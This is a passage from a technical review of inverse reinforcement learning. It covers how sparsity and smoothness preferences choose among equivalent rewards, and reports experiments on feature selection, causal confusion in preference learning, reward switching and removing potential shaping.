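The penalty now selects parcels, even though the demonstrator and the warehouse have not changed. The predictability condition gives the same result. Predicting single labels from parcels requires a coefficient of 2, which is above the limit of 1, but predicting tens of labels requires a coefficient of 0.2. The L0 count does not distinguish between the two rewards in either case, because each uses one feature.

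The standard remedy is to divide every feature by its standard deviation. This makes the choice independent of the units, but it also makes the two features identical in the data, so the penalty has no reason to select either. Any split of the weight between them costs the same. Adding a squared penalty, a combination known as the *elastic net*, produces an even split of 0.5 per parcel and 0.25 per label. (*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) uses an elastic net differently. It penalizes each update to the weights, so that only the most important features change weight at each step.)

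The choice matters when the robot moves to a warehouse that also stores empty boxes with one label each. Suppose it has time either to scan ten empty boxes or to deliver three ordinary parcels. The demonstrator values these options at 0 and 3. A robot that earns 0.5 per label values them at 5 and 3, so it scans the boxes. With the even split, the values are 2.5 and 3, so the robot delivers the parcels, but it would scan boxes instead if it had time for thirteen.

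### Selecting and constructing features

Researchers developed feature selection for IRL because early algorithms had trouble with long lists of features. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed FIRL, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first searches for a reward over the whole state space that explains the examples while staying close to what the current features can express. It then fits a decision tree to that reward, and the tree's branches become the new features. A branch might be "in the right lane and at speed 3". The algorithm drops features that do not help explain the examples.

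They tested FIRL on a simulated highway with a "lawful" driver, who avoids speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw", who avoids speeding near police cars. On the lawful driver, FIRL's policy chose the wrong action 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning, 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 42.7% for a random policy. The expert's average speed was 2.41 and FIRL's was 2.31, but maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which assign weights without selecting features, averaged only about 1.06. Levine and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the number of irrelevant features, which overwhelmed the learning.

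Another of their comparisons shows that summary figures can mislead. They gave a version of maximum margin planning an advantage by including a speed feature they knew to be relevant. This version matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, but its car sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing this expert avoided.

Later methods made the trade-off between simplicity and fit more explicit. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun) allowed nonlinear rewards and estimated how relevant each feature was. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) inferred which combinations of yes-or-no features mattered, and predicted real taxi drivers' behavior with high accuracy.

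A more recent method also automates the choice of candidates. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with every state variable, its square, and every product of two different variables. For CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, four state variables yield 14 candidates. They estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory and use an F-statistic to rank the candidates by how strongly they correlate with that probability. The top candidates enter the reward, and a standard IRL algorithm finds their weights.

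In CartPole, the policy trained on the selected features earned 455 points out of 500. Training on all the candidate features earned 115, hand-picked features 93, and the plain state variables 8. But on the other two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a two-link arm, using all the candidates did about as well as selection, although selection brought the distribution of visited states closer to the expert's.

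These scores measure behavior in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The true reward in CartPole is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and no weighted sum of the 14 candidates can equal a constant, so the method must have found a different reward that leads to similar behavior. The ranking also scores each feature separately, so parcels and labels would get the same score.

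### When a learned reward depends on the wrong feature

People can also teach a reward through *preference-based reward learning*, in which a person picks the better of two recorded trajectories and an algorithm fits a reward that usually gives the chosen one the higher total. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability of choosing A over B as exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R(A) and R(B) are the trajectories' total rewards. With a linear reward, only the differences between the trajectories' feature totals matter, so features whose differences always rise and fall together are as hard to separate as they are in demonstrations.

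Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when such a reward is used to train an agent in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of randomness to an expert policy, and labeled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They trained a neural network on these labels, then trained a policy on the network's reward.

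| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons very well but still led to poor behavior. They scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the problem was in the rewards rather than in policy training. In Reacher, angular velocity was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward depended on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

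The experiments do not test an L1 penalty, which would favor fewer features, because the networks used weight decay, a squared penalty. However, Tien and colleagues did remove the irrelevant inputs by hand, which drastically improved performance in Reacher but did not help in the feeding task. In that task, the learned reward depended on a relevant feature, the position difference, in the wrong way, so selecting the right features would not have fixed the mistake.

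The itch-scratching results suggest that a preference for few features can even be harmful. A successful scratch depends on a combination of the tool's position, its previous position and the force. Removing irrelevant features, enlarging the network and adding data all failed to produce a reward that taught scratching, but supplying a ready-made "scratched" feature improved performance dramatically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network found correlations involving a few variables more readily than the true rule, which involves many. Half Cheetah, by contrast, is a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on one input, forward speed. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward for this task roughly matched the true one on which policy was better. A bias toward few features helps when the intended reward depends on few of the available features.

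### Sparse reward models that people can inspect

Developers use the same kind of comparisons to train chatbots. A *reward model* scores the chatbot's answers, and it too can depend on correlated features. For example, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give longer answers higher scores even when those answers are no more helpful.

Recent work tries to show these dependencies with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. People can often describe what each feature responds to. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on these features, so that a user can trace a score back to a small number of them.

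*SparseRM* (2025) selects the features most associated with preferred or rejected answers and trains a small scoring layer on them. For a dataset about truthfulness, four of the top ten features directly concerned whether a statement is correct. One of the ten was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another as "Concluding or summarizing statements". Ending with a summary does not make an answer more truthful, so the summary feature may only correlate with truthfulness. The preference for few features did not exclude this feature, but it kept the list short enough for a person to notice the problem.

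### Separating features with new environments or questions

When two features move together in the data, a natural remedy is to collect data in which they don't. In the warehouse, a single question would be enough. We could ask the demonstrator to choose between delivering three parcels with one label each and two parcels with two labels each. The first option is worth more if parcels matter (3 versus 2), and the second is worth more if labels matter (2 versus 1.5). The demonstrator's choice would therefore show which feature matters, which no choice of λ could do.

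Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply this idea to chatbots and analyze it with the Lasso. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. Other training pairs place two answers under an unrelated question and label them as tied, which discourages the reward model from using differences in style. (*Selective Tie Learning* also trains on ties and chooses them by their estimated influence on the model's reliance on irrelevant features.)

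In the paper's theory, the rewrites help because varying one attribute at a time lowers the correlations between the columns of the regression, which brings the data closer to the conditions for support recovery. The error then grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The second assumption fails if clearer answers also tend to be longer. In practice, the method raised the accuracy of one reward model on a standard benchmark from 81.2% to 87.8%. It doesn't need a list of irrelevant attributes, but it needs the language model's list of relevant ones, and much of the information about what people want comes from that list.

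Chen and colleagues study agents in simple grid worlds. To choose which trajectories a person should rank, they estimate how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a version of the water-glass task with lava to avoid, their method earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. It had the highest average on five of the six tasks, and every method did poorly on the other. The researchers did five runs per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

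Collecting new data does not always work. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled comparisons between them and the earlier trajectories, and retrained the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed poorly. Their result may have been worse than Chen and colleagues' because they did not choose comparisons to separate particular features, but the tasks also differed.

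In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested how much training on varied tasks helps when an irrelevant feature is perfectly correlated with the intended one. A robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. A reward model working from images predicted 83% of comparisons correctly, but only 17% after the researchers swapped the colors. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was following color. Training on four tasks together, including two where the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy after the swap to 53%. The model also received a description of each task, so it could still learn to follow a different color in each one.

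Their own method attaches a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the model's internal representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder, and trains the aligned part to account for the preference. This raised accuracy after the color swap to 96%. In a version without images, methods that did not use reasons in this way improved only marginally with up to 2,000 comparisons per task, because each new comparison had the same correlation between size and color. Providing reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy after the swap from 54% to 78%. These reasons were synthetic and always correct, whereas real annotators' reasons would be noisier. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly uses plain-language instructions to mask irrelevant features, and its procedure for clarifying vague instructions was right 76.4% of the time.

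Varied data and stated reasons help only if the relevant feature is available to the model. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food's location. The success rate under the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so the robot could do the task without it, but the algorithm could not learn the intended reward.

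## Rewards that change as rarely as possible

The methods so far assume that the demonstrator wants the same thing throughout. A thirsty mouse that drinks and then goes home has two goals in turn, which a single fixed reward would have to blend. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward for every time step. This greatly increases the number of rewards that fit the behavior, so they prefer either rewards that change as few times as possible or rewards that are mixtures of as few features as possible across all time steps.

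### The rewards that fit, as linear equations

The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, T, and gets a bonus for randomness, as in the analysis by Cao and colleagues, whose formula gives every reward that fits a policy π:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, and E averages over the possible next states. No reward remains after the last step, so ν_T is zero.

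The observer knows the policy and the dynamics, so the only unknowns are the rewards r and the values ν. The formula never multiplies them together, so it gives a system of linear equations. The paper's test grid has 25 squares, 5 actions and 50 time steps, which gives 6,250 equations for 6,250 rewards and 1,250 values and leaves 1,250 unknowns free. A preference for simplicity is then an objective to minimize over the solutions. Unlike Ng and Russell's program, this minimization has no λ to set, because every solution fits the policy exactly.

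If the reward never changes, there are only 125 reward values to find, and the 6,250 equations have 1,375 unknowns. For most policies the equations have no solution, and for the rest they leave little choice of reward. Keeping the reward constant even rules out most shaping. The potential has to be zero in every state at the deadline, so a shaped reward would normally have to change as the deadline approaches.

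In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) checked how precisely a policy determines the reward when the reward is assumed to be constant over time. In an open 5 by 5 grid, the policy determined the reward up to an added constant. In a version with a wall, an agent starting in the bottom left corner could only move up until it had passed the wall, so the rewards along that stretch could take other values without affecting its behavior. Even when the reward really is constant over time, it can therefore remain ambiguous where the agent has no real choice.

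### Fewest switches

A switch is a time step at which the reward differs from the previous one. Minimizing the number of switches is a sparsity problem because it means making as many step-to-step differences as possible zero. Ozay, Sznaier and colleagues had used the same idea in *A Sparsification Approach to Set Membership Identification of Switched Affine Systems* (2012) for control systems that jump between several models. Sparsity problems are generally hard to solve exactly, but this one takes little computation because the time steps are ordered.

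The algorithm starts at the last step and extends a stretch backward for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy throughout it. It then starts a new stretch, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. It finds each boundary by bisection, which works because a constant reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it.

This algorithm finds an explanation with the fewest switches, although greedy algorithms, which never revisit a choice, often miss the best overall answer. Suppose that in a ten-step episode its last stretch covers steps 7 to 10, because no constant reward explains steps 6 to 10. In any other explanation, the last stretch must also start at step 7 or later, so the stretch before it ends at step 6 or later. If no constant reward explains steps 3 to 6, that earlier stretch can't start before step 4, which is where the algorithm's own second-to-last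 stretch starts. Repeating this argument shows that no other explanation can reach further back with the same number of stretches, so none has fewer switches.

This argument assumes that whether a constant reward explains steps 3 to 6 does not depend on the reward chosen for the later steps. The later reward does determine how valuable each square is at the end of step 6. But if those values change by c(s), we can compensate by adding c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward at every step of the earlier stretch. This is a shaping term, and because it is the same at every step, the reward stays constant. (The published proof changes only the last reward in the stretch, which would introduce a switch. The theorem is still true, because shaping every step repairs the proof.)

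The same calculation shows how errors spread. If the algorithm infers the wrong reward for a later stretch, it can still find a reward that explains the earlier behavior perfectly but contains an unwanted shaping term.

### Fewest features

The second preference allows the reward to change at every step, as long as each reward is a mixture of the same few maps, which are features that assign a number to each state and action. For example, the reward might be 0.8 × home + 0.2 × water at one time and 0.3 × home + 0.7 × water later. An L1 penalty could choose among known features, but here the maps are unknown.

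Solving for the maps and their weights together would make the equations nonlinear, because unknowns would be multiplied by each other. Shehab and colleagues avoid this by arranging the rewards in a matrix, with one column for each time step and one row for each state-action pair. If every column is a mixture of two maps, the matrix has *rank* at most 2, so they can look for the lowest-rank solution first and extract the maps afterward.

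Minimizing rank is also hard, so they minimize the *nuclear norm* instead. Every matrix has a list of nonnegative numbers called singular values. The rank is how many of them are nonzero, and the nuclear norm is their sum, so the nuclear norm stands in for the rank as the L1 norm stands in for the L0 count. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) proved in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that minimizing the nuclear norm finds the lowest-rank solution under a condition called restricted isometry. Roughly, the linear map that defines the equations has to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Certain kinds of random equations very probably satisfy this condition if there are enough of them.

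The reward equations don't satisfy the condition for this guarantee. Adding a constant to every reward at one time step leaves the policy unchanged, because the agent collects the constant whatever it does. A matrix containing only such constants has rank 1, and adding it to the rewards doesn't affect whether they satisfy the equations. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, although the method may still work in practice. Shehab and colleagues also tried a refined version of the nuclear norm and got identical results.

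The nuclear norm does determine the added constant, but in a way unrelated to the demonstrator. The norm is smallest when the rewards at each time step average zero, so it is lower for a home map with 0.96 at home and −0.04 in the other 24 squares than for one with 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The two maps are equivalent here, but they would not be if the agent could end the episode early.

Finding the right rank doesn't identify the individual features either. For example, the maps "home plus water" and "home minus water", with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, give the same reward as "home" and "water" with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Shehab and colleagues aligned their maps with the true features before comparing them, and the aligned maps matched well. But an observer who didn't already know the true features couldn't have aligned the maps this way.

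### How much data it takes to find five switches

The first test used rewards with five switches at random times. The initial rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and each switch added a random amount to every reward, with a maximum that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 across switches. For each of ten reward functions, the researchers ran the algorithm on the exact policy and on policies estimated from demonstrations. They scored the algorithm's switch times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect division of the episode and averages 0 for random divisions.

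| Demonstrations | Adjusted Rand index | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

The algorithm found all five switches from the exact policy and from 8 million demonstrations, but only about one from 200,000 demonstrations. These scores measure only the timing of the switches, so they don't show whether the rewards between switches were right.

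The missing switches are a result of how the method handles uncertainty. It estimates each action's probability by counting how often the demonstrator took that action in each square at each time step. Small errors in these estimates would make the equations unsolvable with few switches, so the method accepts any reward that comes within an error band. If a square has n visits at a given time, the estimated probability may be off by

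ε = √(log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n)

where δ is the confidence level, here 0.9999. The corresponding band for the logarithm of an estimated probability p is ε/(p − ε) in each direction. If 200,000 demonstrations spread evenly over the 25 squares, each square has 8,000 visits per time step, and ε is about 0.025. For an action with a probability of 0.2, the band is then ±0.14, which is wide enough to hide a switch that adds at most 0.1 to each reward. With 8 million demonstrations, the band narrows to ±0.02.

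As long as the band contains the true policy, the algorithm can find too few switches but not too many, because the true reward, which has five, is among the candidates. In the experiments it never found too many. Shehab and colleagues present the lower count as explaining uncertain data with a simpler reward model, which is reasonable if the user treats the answer as a lower bound. A user with 200,000 demonstrations would be right to conclude that the reward changed at least once but wrong to conclude that it changed only once, and the returned reward function doesn't show whether its count is exact or too low.

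Real studies have far less data. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, tested their method on 200 simulated trajectories because they had about that many from real mice. If those trajectories were spread evenly across the squares, each square would have 8 visits per time step, and ε would be 0.79. That is larger than most of the probabilities in question, so the band would be meaningless.

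Ashwood and colleagues need less data because they assume more. They fix the number of maps and assume that the weights follow a random walk, in which each weight changes by a small random amount at every step.

### Transfer to new grids

The second test applied the low-rank method to Ashwood and colleagues' grid, which has a home square and a water square. The true reward was a mixture of two maps, one for each of these squares, with weights that followed a random walk. This reward is about as complex as possible under the first preference, because it changes at every step, but very simple under the second, because it combines only two maps.

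Shehab and colleagues learned rewards from the exact policy in the open grid, then computed the best policy for each reward in two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had sticky squares where the agent stayed put with probability 0.8 whatever action it took. Rewards that were equivalent in the open grid could lead to different policies in the altered grids, which could reveal a bad choice among them.

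The score is the log-likelihood that each policy assigns to trajectories from the truly optimal policy, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Constant reward (maximum entropy IRL) | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
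| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward came closest to the true one in both grids. It closed 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and using the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. In the grid with barriers, the other two learned rewards did worse than reusing the old policy.

The competing methods had some advantages. Ashwood and colleagues' method assumes a random walk, which is how the true weights were generated, and the constant-reward method received the true features. But a constant reward could not have represented this demonstrator's changing weights. The table also has no error bars, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary with a different random walk.

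The true rewards in both tests were simple in the way each method favored, with five switches in the first test and rank 2 in the second. The experiments show that each preference can recover the intended reward when it is simple in that way, but they don't test what happens when it isn't. Suppose a demonstrator's thirst grows a little at every step. With limited data, the switching method would probably return a few sudden changes, because a reward with a few jumps fits within the error band and has fewer switches than one that changes at every step.

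### Do real demonstrators switch?

Some evidence suggests that they do. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) fits a model with a few distinct rewards to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a 127-node maze. The fitted model had three modes, which the paper describes as seeking water, going home and exploring, and it predicted held-out behavior better than an earlier switching model (a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73). On recordings of people operating robot arms, the model separated phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

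However, their training objective for the mice penalized rapid switching, which partly explains the long, clean segments. They also chose the number of modes in advance, though adding a fourth did little to improve predictions. Ashwood and colleagues had already described the same mice with gradually changing weights and obtained readable home and water maps. The comparison with another switching model does not show whether sudden or gradual change is closer to the truth.

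These mice also raise a problem that more data would not solve. Shehab and colleagues' reward depends only on the time step, so every demonstration must switch rewards at the same moment. But a mouse is more likely to turn for home once it has drunk, which happens at a different time on each run. Pooling these runs would make many sudden switches look like a gradual change, and with enough data the method would infer many small switches that no individual mouse made. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by inferring the switches separately in each demonstration, based on what has happened in it so far. In one of their simulations, the agent becomes more likely to give up on its goal each time it runs into a barrier, and the switches their model inferred followed this hidden frustration.

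## Recovering a goal reward by removing shaping

Shaping doesn't change how a reward ranks policies, but it can make the reward very hard to read. Jenner and Gleave tried to undo it so that people could inspect a learned reward before deployment. They started from an existing reward function, typically a neural network trained by another algorithm, rather than from behavior, and looked for the simplest reward that differed from it only by potential shaping. People can also check a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. But that takes a lot of compute, and if the agent does badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault.

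### The search over potentials

Call the given reward r. Every potential Φ yields an equivalent reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the method searches for the Φ that minimizes a cost J(r′). In a small grid, Φ is a table with one number per square. In larger problems, it is a linear function or a small neural network. Gradient descent changes Φ in small steps that lower the cost. The method only needs the value of r on individual transitions, so r can be any kind of model. Jenner and Gleave keep the scale of the reward fixed, because shrinking it would also lower the cost.

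The sparsity cost is the average over a set of transitions of either |r′| (the L1 version) or log(1 + |r′|). The logarithmic version is closer to counting nonzero entries. A reward of 1 on one transition and a reward of 0.1 on each of ten transitions have the same L1 total, but their logarithmic totals are 0.69 and 0.95, so minimizing the logarithmic cost favors the single large reward.

The alternative is a smoothness cost, which applies the same two functions to the difference between consecutive rewards along a path. A reader can follow a smooth reward's trend over time without studying every transition.

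### A goal hidden under shaping

The main test used a 10 by 10 grid whose true reward was 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. Jenner and Gleave shaped this reward with three different potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The shaped rewards were much harder to understand. After the search, all three looked close to the original, whether the search optimized for sparsity or smoothness. The search left the unshaped reward largely unchanged.

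A second true reward favored a particular diagonal path to the goal. This reward is not sparse and its L1 cost is fairly high, but the shaped versions have an even higher L1 cost. The method again recovered something similar to the original. A reward therefore doesn't have to be sparse to be recoverable, as long as shaping raises its L1 cost.

Jenner and Gleave judged these recoveries by comparing heatmaps visually. They did not measure how close the recovered rewards were to the true reward or test whether other people understood them better. The true reward was also simple to begin with. The goal reward and its three shaped versions belong to the same equivalence class, so a perfect search would return the same answer for all four. If a designer had meant to reward each step of progress toward the goal, the method would have removed that reward too.

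### Why the goal reward had the lowest cost

The same costs do not recover the goal reward in the four-square corridor. Both sparsity costs are lowest for the reward in the earlier table that penalizes moving left. The smoothness cost selects a third equivalent reward, a penalty of 1/9 for every step, including the last. Its smoothness cost is zero because consecutive rewards are always equal. "Reach square 4", "don't turn back" and "don't waste time" are all readable descriptions of the same task, and the choice of cost determines which one the reader sees.

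A larger grid changes the comparison. Suppose an agent in a 10 by 10 grid can move to a neighboring square or stay put, entering one corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Two squares border the corner, so the goal reward has two nonzero entries and an L1 total of 2. The corresponding list of fines covers 277 of the 457 transitions and totals about 21. The goal reward here has the lowest L1 total of any reward in its class.

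But the fines shrink as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.999, the fine is at most 0.001 for staying put and at most about 0.002 for moving away. The fines total about 0.45, so their L1 norm is again smaller than the goal reward's. Whether an L1 search returns the goal reward therefore depends on the grid size and the discount factor, neither of which has anything to do with what the designer wanted.

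The test also averaged the cost over every possible transition. An expert in the corridor makes only three moves, all to the right, and the list of fines is zero on all of them. A sparsity cost that counted only those moves would therefore be zero for this reward. More generally, in a deterministic environment, the shaped reward is zero along any path that never repeats a state if each state's potential equals the discounted reward still to come, whatever the original reward was. Because the test counts the transitions the expert avoids, any reward the search moves onto them still adds to the cost.

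### Learned rewards stayed noisy

A learned reward may not be exactly equivalent to a simple one, as the disguised rewards were. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on both grid tasks in two ways. The first was *adversarial IRL*, in which a network learns to distinguish an expert's transitions from those of an agent that is training on the network's own reward. The second used preference comparisons labeled according to the true reward.

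The rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. The adversarial IRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave interpreted the remaining noise as error in the learned models rather than as a complicated but valid version of the true reward.

Counting the grid's transitions and potentials supports this reading. There are 460 transitions, including staying put, but only 100 potentials, so shaping can't cancel most kinds of noise. Suppose a learned reward gives 0.3 and then 0.1 for going up and then right, but 0.2 and then 0.1 for going right and then up. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 0.39 and 0.29. The two routes have the same length and endpoints, so any potential changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the gap of 0.1. Under the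 true reward, the two totals would be equal away from the goal, so the gap there is noise that shaping can't remove.

A larger equivalence class might absorb more of the noise, but the cleaned-up reward might then have a different best policy from the learned reward in a new environment, so the reader would be inspecting the wrong reward.

A separate experiment in Gleave's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), also points to errors in the models. Gleave compared learned rewards with the true one in a maze task, using a distance that ignores shaping and scale. The distance was about 0.07 for a reward learned from preferences, but 0.57 and 0.78 for two versions of adversarial IRL. New agents trained on the adversarial rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. But the agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards earned −5.4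 and −5.1. The adversarial rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions their own agents took and wrong elsewhere, and no choice of potential could correct those errors.

### Mountain car

Because mountain car has infinitely many transitions, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert runs and computed the cost on transitions from the same distribution as those plotted.

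They first disguised the true reward with three potentials. For the two linear ones, the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, up to an added constant. For a more complex potential, the search simplified the reward considerably but did not fully recover it, and the L1 costs seemed to do worse than the logarithmic ones. The smoothness cost can't determine an added constant at all when a task never ends, because it depends only on differences between rewards. (Such a constant can matter when episodes end, as in the corridor.)

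They then trained two reward models on simulated preferences, one set generated from the true reward and the other from the true reward plus shaping by the optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Both models were still noisy after the search, but they were clearly simpler, especially the one trained on preferences from the shaped reward. Sparsity worked better than smoothness here.

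Jenner and Gleave again attribute the leftover noise to the models, since the same procedure had produced clean curves from the disguised true reward. This inference is weaker here than in the grid, because a path in a continuous task hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so a sufficiently jagged potential could cancel almost any noise along it. The results show only that the fairly smooth potentials they used could not remove the noise. That is still informative, since a reader would learn nothing about the reward from a potential that cancels noise point by point.

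### Several readable versions instead of one answer

Jenner and Gleave do not claim that the simplest equivalent reward is the one the designer had in mind. They note that a reward can be easy to understand for many reasons. For example, a reward that takes one value in the left half of a grid and another in the right half is easy to understand even though it is not sparse. They recommend running the search with several cost functions and showing the user all the results, listing those with the lowest cost first if the costs are comparable.

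This aim is easier to achieve than finding the intended reward. All the versions rank policies identically, so a serious mistake that a reader finds in one is also in the original. If the sparse version is confusing, the smooth one may be clearer, and a poor choice of cost function wastes only the reader's time. An IRL algorithm that must return a single reward can't leave the choice to a reader.

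A result that stays noisy under every cost function is also a useful warning that the model may not be a simple reward with shaping added, though it can't show exactly what is wrong.

Later papers have mostly described the method without testing it further. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists it as a way to evaluate reward models. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) objects that interpretable representations can hurt performance, and explains the original reward through examples instead. This objection is weaker when people only read the simplified reward and the agent still trains on the original.

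Work on the language-model reward models behind chatbots has instead examined the inside of the network. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) traces a reward model's score to the components that contribute to it, whereas Jenner and Gleave's search treats the network as a black box and simplifies its output.

### Other ways to choose among equivalent rewards

Some researchers need a single representative of each class to compare rewards. A sensible distance measure should assign zero to two rewards that differ only by shaping, and an easy way to ensure this is to convert both to the same standard form first. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that every shaping class contains exactly one reward for which, in every state, the total reward on outgoing transitions equals the discounted total on incoming ones (with suitable weights on states and transitions). This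 reward also has the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) in its class.

Minimizing the L2 norm gives a unique reward, but one that is hard to read. In the corridor, with the terminal square's potential fixed at zero, the reward with the smallest L2 norm is nonzero on all six transitions. It subtracts between 0.07 and 0.12 for each ordinary step and adds 0.05 for entering square 4. The L2 norm spreads the reward out because squaring penalizes large entries disproportionately. *STARC* (2023) considers classes that also include redistribution among successor states, and shows that any weighted L2 norm still has a unique minimum. Skalse notes that the minimum need not be unique for the norm that measures only the largest entry. Comparing rewards requires only a consistent choice from each class, so none of these results helps identify which member a designer intended.

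Other work favors sparse or smooth rewards during learning, which can change the behavior the reward produces. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that recovered rewards were much closer to the expert's when the algorithm limited their L1 norm. The paper attributes this to sparsity and stresses that the choice of norm matters. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) penalize differences between successive rewards in a system that learns to play capture-the-flag with robotic boats. Their penalty resembles Jenner and Gleave's smoothness cost but can alter the ranking of policies, because it can change the reward in ways other than shaping.

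The results for smoothness are mixed. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, gave an IRL algorithm five sets of demonstrations in which experts crossed a grid horizontally by different routes. They limited how sharply the reward could change with its input, which is different from smoothness over time. The learned reward was more succinct but no longer increased in the direction of the goal, the one thing all the experts had in common.

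They also tested how well such rewards transferred to simulated robots after a change in friction. With adversarial IRL, the smoothness penalty raised a two-legged walker's true return from about −4 to 3,429 but lowered a humanoid's from 4,507 to 1,433. With their own penalty, which favors rewards that explain every expert's demonstrations equally well, the true return was 4,167 for the walker and 4,757 for the humanoid.

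## When the sparsest equivalent reward is not the one the designer wrote

In the 10 by 10 grid, the designer wrote a goal reward, and Jenner and Gleave's search for a sparse equivalent also returned a goal reward. In the two invented examples below, a preference for sparsity replaces the designer's penalty on time with a goal reward in the first, and the designer's goal reward with a reward for a single choice in the second. Both examples use γ = 0.9.

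### A cost for every step

A designer wants a robot to reach a charging station quickly and writes a reward of −1 for every step, including the one that enters the station, which is terminal. Now set Φ = −10 everywhere except at the station, where it has to be 0. A step that stays outside the station gets a shaped reward of

−1 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 0

and the step into the station gets

−1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 9.

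The step cost is therefore equivalent to a reward of 9 for entering the station and 0 for everything else. For a robot n steps away, the designer's reward adds up to −10 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ and the goal reward to 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The two totals always differ by 10, so they rank all routes the same way.

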